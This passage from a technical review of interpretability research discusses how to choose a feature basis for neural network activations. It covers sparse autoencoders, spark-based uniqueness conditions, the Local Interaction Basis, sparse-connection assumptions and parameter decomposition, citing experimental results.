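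Many of the most interesting comparisons fail the second condition. In the example of animals and dogs, "animal" and "whole dog" are 45° apart, so the test would exclude the pair. Making "whole dog" perpendicular to "animal" would turn it into the separate "dog" feature of the rival dictionary, and the test would then give the same result for both dictionaries.

### A follow-up that casts doubt on the method

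The only follow-up test so far appears to come from the researchers themselves. Ferreira da Silva reports that they applied the method to Jacobian-lens directions, the token-labelled directions that Gurnee and colleagues derived from a model's average derivatives. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a model in which *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* had replicated the core claims about the lens. At layer 36 of 64, they tested 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words and found no sign that later layers responded specially to these directions rather than to mixtures of them. Contrastive directions in the same model did have exponents above 2.

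This result seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Gurnee and colleagues that swapping lens directions changes what a model reports. Ferreira da Silva writes that the result lowered the researchers' trust in the lens, and also in their own method because the lens otherwise seems to work well.

The two findings may be compatible. A lens vector is a direction for reading out a concept, and the model may represent the concept along a different direction. Lens vectors may also overlap in the features they involve, which would bring the exponent close to 2 even if later layers respond strongly to each of them. For English words, the researchers found only one pair of lens directions with a cosine below 0.1. The Chinese pairs overlapped less, but two nearly perpendicular directions can still share many features if some of the shared contributions have opposite signs.

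## Choosing a feature basis by sparsity or simplicity

The responses of later layers often fit more than one dictionary, so researchers have to add a criterion of their own to choose between them. They usually require either that few features are active at a time or that the network's computation looks simple when described in terms of the features.

### When a sparse code is unique

An overcomplete dictionary gives every activation vector infinitely many codes, but often only one of them is sparse. The classical condition for a unique sparse code uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its entries that are linearly dependent. As Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, if the spark is greater than 2k, no activation vector has two different codes with at most k active entries. Suppose two such codes, a and a′,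 give the same vector under the dictionary D, so Da = Da′. Then D(a − a′) = 0, and a − a′ has at most 2k non-zero coefficients. Since 2k is less than the spark, the dictionary entries with those coefficients are linearly independent, so a − a′ must be zero.

The three directions at 120° in a plane have a spark of 3, because any two of them are independent and all three add to zero. Codes with one active entry are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, since f₁ + f₂ = −f₃ and so (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same vector. If coefficients cannot be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders (SAEs), codes with two active entries are also unique, because each vector lies in only one of the three sectors between the directions.

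In d dimensions, an overcomplete dictionary of random directions almost certainly has a spark of d + 1. For a stream of 1,280 dimensions, this makes codes with up to k = 640 active entries unique, well above the 32 to 150 that SAEs commonly use. Reparameterizing by any invertible matrix M preserves this uniqueness, because M neither creates nor removes linear dependencies.

If the activations come from such a dictionary and contain enough different combinations of entries, they determine the dictionary too, apart from the order and scale of its entries. But training may not find it. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, which easily satisfies the condition. Ordinary SAEs learned directions with an average cosine of only 0.48 with the true ones. An SAE variant that orders its entries by importance reached 0.81.

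### What sparse autoencoders can recover

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE's training objective can favour the true features if they are so sparse that inputs almost never contain two at once. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product and that the SAE have at least as many entries as there are features. The inner-product condition limits the theorem to at most two features per dimension, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions with no positive inner products between them.

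Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study classifiers whose labels depend on a long list of sparse properties. They prove that the best classifier with enough dimensions represents these properties up to a linear map, so identifying them also requires sparsity. If any 2k columns of the map are linearly independent (a spark greater than 2k) and at most k properties are present at once, each activation vector matches only one sparse list. In simulations, dictionary learning recovered the properties with an average correlation of about 0.86 when one was present at a time, and did notably worse when more were present. Zhou and Klindt leave open whether real data come from a true sparse process.

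Even a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every SAE encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations equally well with different active entries. They also prove that two SAEs learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if both have a small reconstruction error, the data contain varied combinations of entries, and the entries active on any two inputs, taken together, form a nearly perpendicular set.

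The experiments tested three changes to the standard SAE design: allowing negative coefficients, penalizing entries that are far from perpendicular to each other, and using a more powerful encoder. The table compares SAEs trained from different random starting points, on artificial data and on activations from Pythia-160M. Overlap is the number of entries active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

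| SAE design | Artificial data: cosine of matched entries | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: cosine of matched entries | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| All three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With all three changes, the SAEs agreed almost perfectly on the artificial data. On Pythia they agreed slightly less than standard SAEs did, although they had the lowest reconstruction error of all. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on Pythia to difficulties in training. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. Shi and colleagues note more generally that a recovery theorem applies to a real model only if the model satisfies the theorem's assumptions, or if another result covers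 the case where it violates them.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal sparse dictionary must meet, without assuming anything about where the activations come from. One condition is that no entry can be active only when a particular other entry is active. This rules out having entries for both "animal" and "dog", since a dog is always an animal. It also explains why an SAE entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits in larger SAEs into separate entries for base64 digits, letters and other characters. The objective forces this split even if the network represents the general category. As the dictionary gets wider, it divides the data more finely, until every direction in which an activation vector points has its own entry.

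Dorrell's conditions held for real SAEs on their training data, and failed increasingly on data less similar to it. The dictionary an SAE learns therefore depends on its objective, its width and its training data. If we replaced all the later layers with a different network, an SAE trained only on the activations would still learn the same dictionary.

### Coloured shapes

In Chughtai and Bushnaq's example of coloured shapes, an SAE learns one dictionary entry for each object, such as a blue square, instead of separate entries for colours and shapes. It does this regardless of what the later layers read. If b, r, s and c are the directions for blue, red, square and circle, the four objects have activation vectors b + s, b + c, r + s and r + c.

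Suppose the four colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The sparsity penalty for a blue square is then proportional to 2 if the entries are colours and shapes, and to √2 (about 1.41) if they are whole objects rescaled to length 1.

To convert a code for whole objects into a code for colours and shapes, we multiply it by the matrix

B =
| | Blue square | Blue circle | Red square | Red circle |
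|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last columns of B have the same sum as the middle two, so B has rank 3 and no inverse. If activation vectors add when two objects are present, a blue square with a red circle gives the same vector as a blue circle with a red square. The dictionary of whole objects has a spark of 4, which guarantees a unique code for one object but not for two.

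The objects span only three dimensions. Adding any vector to both colours and subtracting it from both shapes leaves every object unchanged, and one such choice puts all four colour and shape entries in the same three dimensions. Both dictionaries then have four entries in three dimensions, so changing from one to the other re-describes the activations with another overcomplete code and is not an invertible change of basis.

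### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq use "features of the activations" for the entries that give the shortest description of the activation vectors, and "features of the model" for the features that give the simplest causal graph of the model's computation. Each node in this graph is a feature, and an edge connects two features if the earlier one helps to compute the later one.

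Suppose the next layer has one linear reader for each colour and one for each shape. The reader for blue needs one edge if the basis has a "blue" feature, or one edge per blue object if the basis has a feature for each object instead. The table also shows a larger example with ten colours and ten shapes.

| Dictionary | Number of entries | Active per object | Edges to the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
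| 2 colours and 2 shapes | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 whole objects | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 colours and 10 shapes | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 whole objects | 100 | 1 | 200 |

Minimizing the number of active entries favours features for whole objects, while minimizing the number of edges favours features for colours and shapes. The edge count depends on how later layers use the features, which the activations alone do not reveal. For example, if ten neurons jointly approximate x² and the next layer uses only that result, only one direction in their ten-dimensional space matters. The next layer's weights show which one, but a dictionary fitted to the neurons' activations would probably miss it.

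### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find a model's features by looking for a basis with few interactions between adjacent layers. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, though the features need not lie along its neurons.

The method starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, it discards directions along which the activations hardly vary and rescales the others so that the activations vary equally along each. It then computes the derivative of each feature of the next layer with respect to each remaining direction, stacks these derivatives for all inputs into one matrix, and takes the matrix's right singular vectors as the new basis. It also drops directions that hardly affect the next layer. The rescaling reduces any invertible change of basis to a rotation, and the singular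 vectors rotate with the activations. Two networks related by a reparameterization therefore get the same features if the singular values are distinct.

In small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, this basis needed fewer edges than principal components at every layer and in all five training runs. In one classifier, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep almost all of its accuracy. A single direction in each layer also captured most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, which principal components spread over several. In small transformers trained on addition modulo 113, this basis always needed fewer edges across the attention layer, but across the MLP it did so in only three of five models.

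The method brought little benefit in GPT-2 small. In both bases, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions by letting the loss rise by 0.1, and the new basis was only slightly better. Its features were no easier to interpret than principal components. This could be because language models have more features than dimensions, while the method assumes they don't. Bushnaq and colleagues also haven't proved that their basis gives the fewest interactions over a whole dataset, so a better basis might exist.

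### Sparse connections as an assumption

The function a network computes does not require its features to have few connections. Suppose two linear readers have reading directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the dictionary contains these same directions, each reader connects to one entry, giving two edges. Changing the dictionary to (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives four edges, but the readers return the same values. In general, changing the dictionary from D to DB changes the connections from WD to WDB, and most choices of B destroy any sparsity.

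Sparse connections can also be trivial to obtain. If d readers have linearly independent reading directions in d dimensions, their weights form an invertible matrix W. With the columns of W⁻¹ as the dictionary, each reader connects to exactly one entry, because WW⁻¹ is the identity. This works even if the weights are random. Similarly, at any single input, the singular value decomposition gives a basis for each of two layers in which the matrix of derivatives between them is diagonal.

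Sparsity is more informative when there are more readers than dimensions. A dictionary entry has no edge to a reader if the two are perpendicular. In d dimensions, an entry can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 random reading directions, so an MLP with 4d randomly weighted neurons would keep at least three quarters of its possible edges, whatever the dictionary. If some dictionary gave a trained MLP far fewer edges, the MLP's weights would have a structure that random weights lack. Real connections are usually small rather than exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting a connection as an edge and apply the same threshold to a random control.

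People assume sparse connections partly for a practical reason, since a graph in which everything affects everything explains very little. The image classifiers are also evidence that some trained networks can work with few connections. However, some features have broad effects. In GPT-2, features for a token's position influenced most outputs of an attention layer, and normalization links every feature to all the others through a shared scale factor. A method that minimizes edges may break up or hide such features even when those features describe the computation correctly.

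### Decomposing the weights

Another approach looks for simple parts in the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads along one direction v and writes along another direction u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the directions v can form an overcomplete set. The directions v also don't have to match the directions along which individual neurons read.

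Earlier versions of parameter decomposition, from 2025, mostly dealt with toy networks. The 2026 version decomposes all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model, which hold about 28 million of its 67 million parameters. It leaves out the embedding and unembedding matrices. Training looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any token. Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's output much. The method tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

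In the example of coloured shapes, this requirement favours colours over whole objects. Suppose we split a piece of the weights that detects "blue" into one piece for blue squares and another for blue circles. The blue-square piece should return 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle. But a blue square plus a red circle is the same vector as a blue circle plus a red square, so the blue-square piece must return different values for the two red objects. At least one of these values is not zero, and the blue-circle piece has to cancel it. Both new pieces are therefore needed on that red object, although the original piece could be removed there without changing the output.

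These criteria do not depend on the stream's coordinates. If we reparameterize the stream with M, a piece uvᵀ in a reading matrix becomes uvᵀM⁻¹, which is still a single piece and has the same effect on the output.

The language model's decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token. When the number of available pieces varied by a factor of eight, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which replace MLP layers with sparse dictionaries, used more entries whenever more were available. This suggests that the pieces do not split the way SAE features do.

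The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the necessary pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training compute. Damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces were also easy to find. In a search for the worst one, the divergence from the original output probabilities was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. This weakens the argument against splitting, which assumes that any combination of unnecessary pieces can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because a search can exploit random interference from many unused pieces, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

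A small number of pieces also doesn't guarantee a simple computation. In some decompositions, one piece seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, depending on whether its input was positive or negative. The researchers added a penalty on how often each piece is necessary, which encourages such pieces to split, but they regard it as only one possible measure of simplicity. Their graphs show how strongly pieces influence one another but don't fully describe how the pieces combine in the activation functions.

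### Features without a single dictionary

Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on both methods, objects that a model's features need not form a single basis or dictionary. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace spanned by attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read "size", which also applies to houses. Either the animals or the attributes can account for the whole activation vector in this subspace, so a dictionary that includes both gives twice the vector. Halving all the coefficients would correct the sum, but they would no longer be the values that the circuits read. If the dictionary contains only animals, the "size" circuit needs up to 1,000 edges to connect it to them. If it contains only attributes and treats an elephant as a combination of them, every circuit that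 reads "elephant" needs 50 edges and looks more complicated than it is. Bushnaq therefore suggests separating the circuits first and then looking at which directions each one reads and writes, without requiring them all to use the same dictionary.
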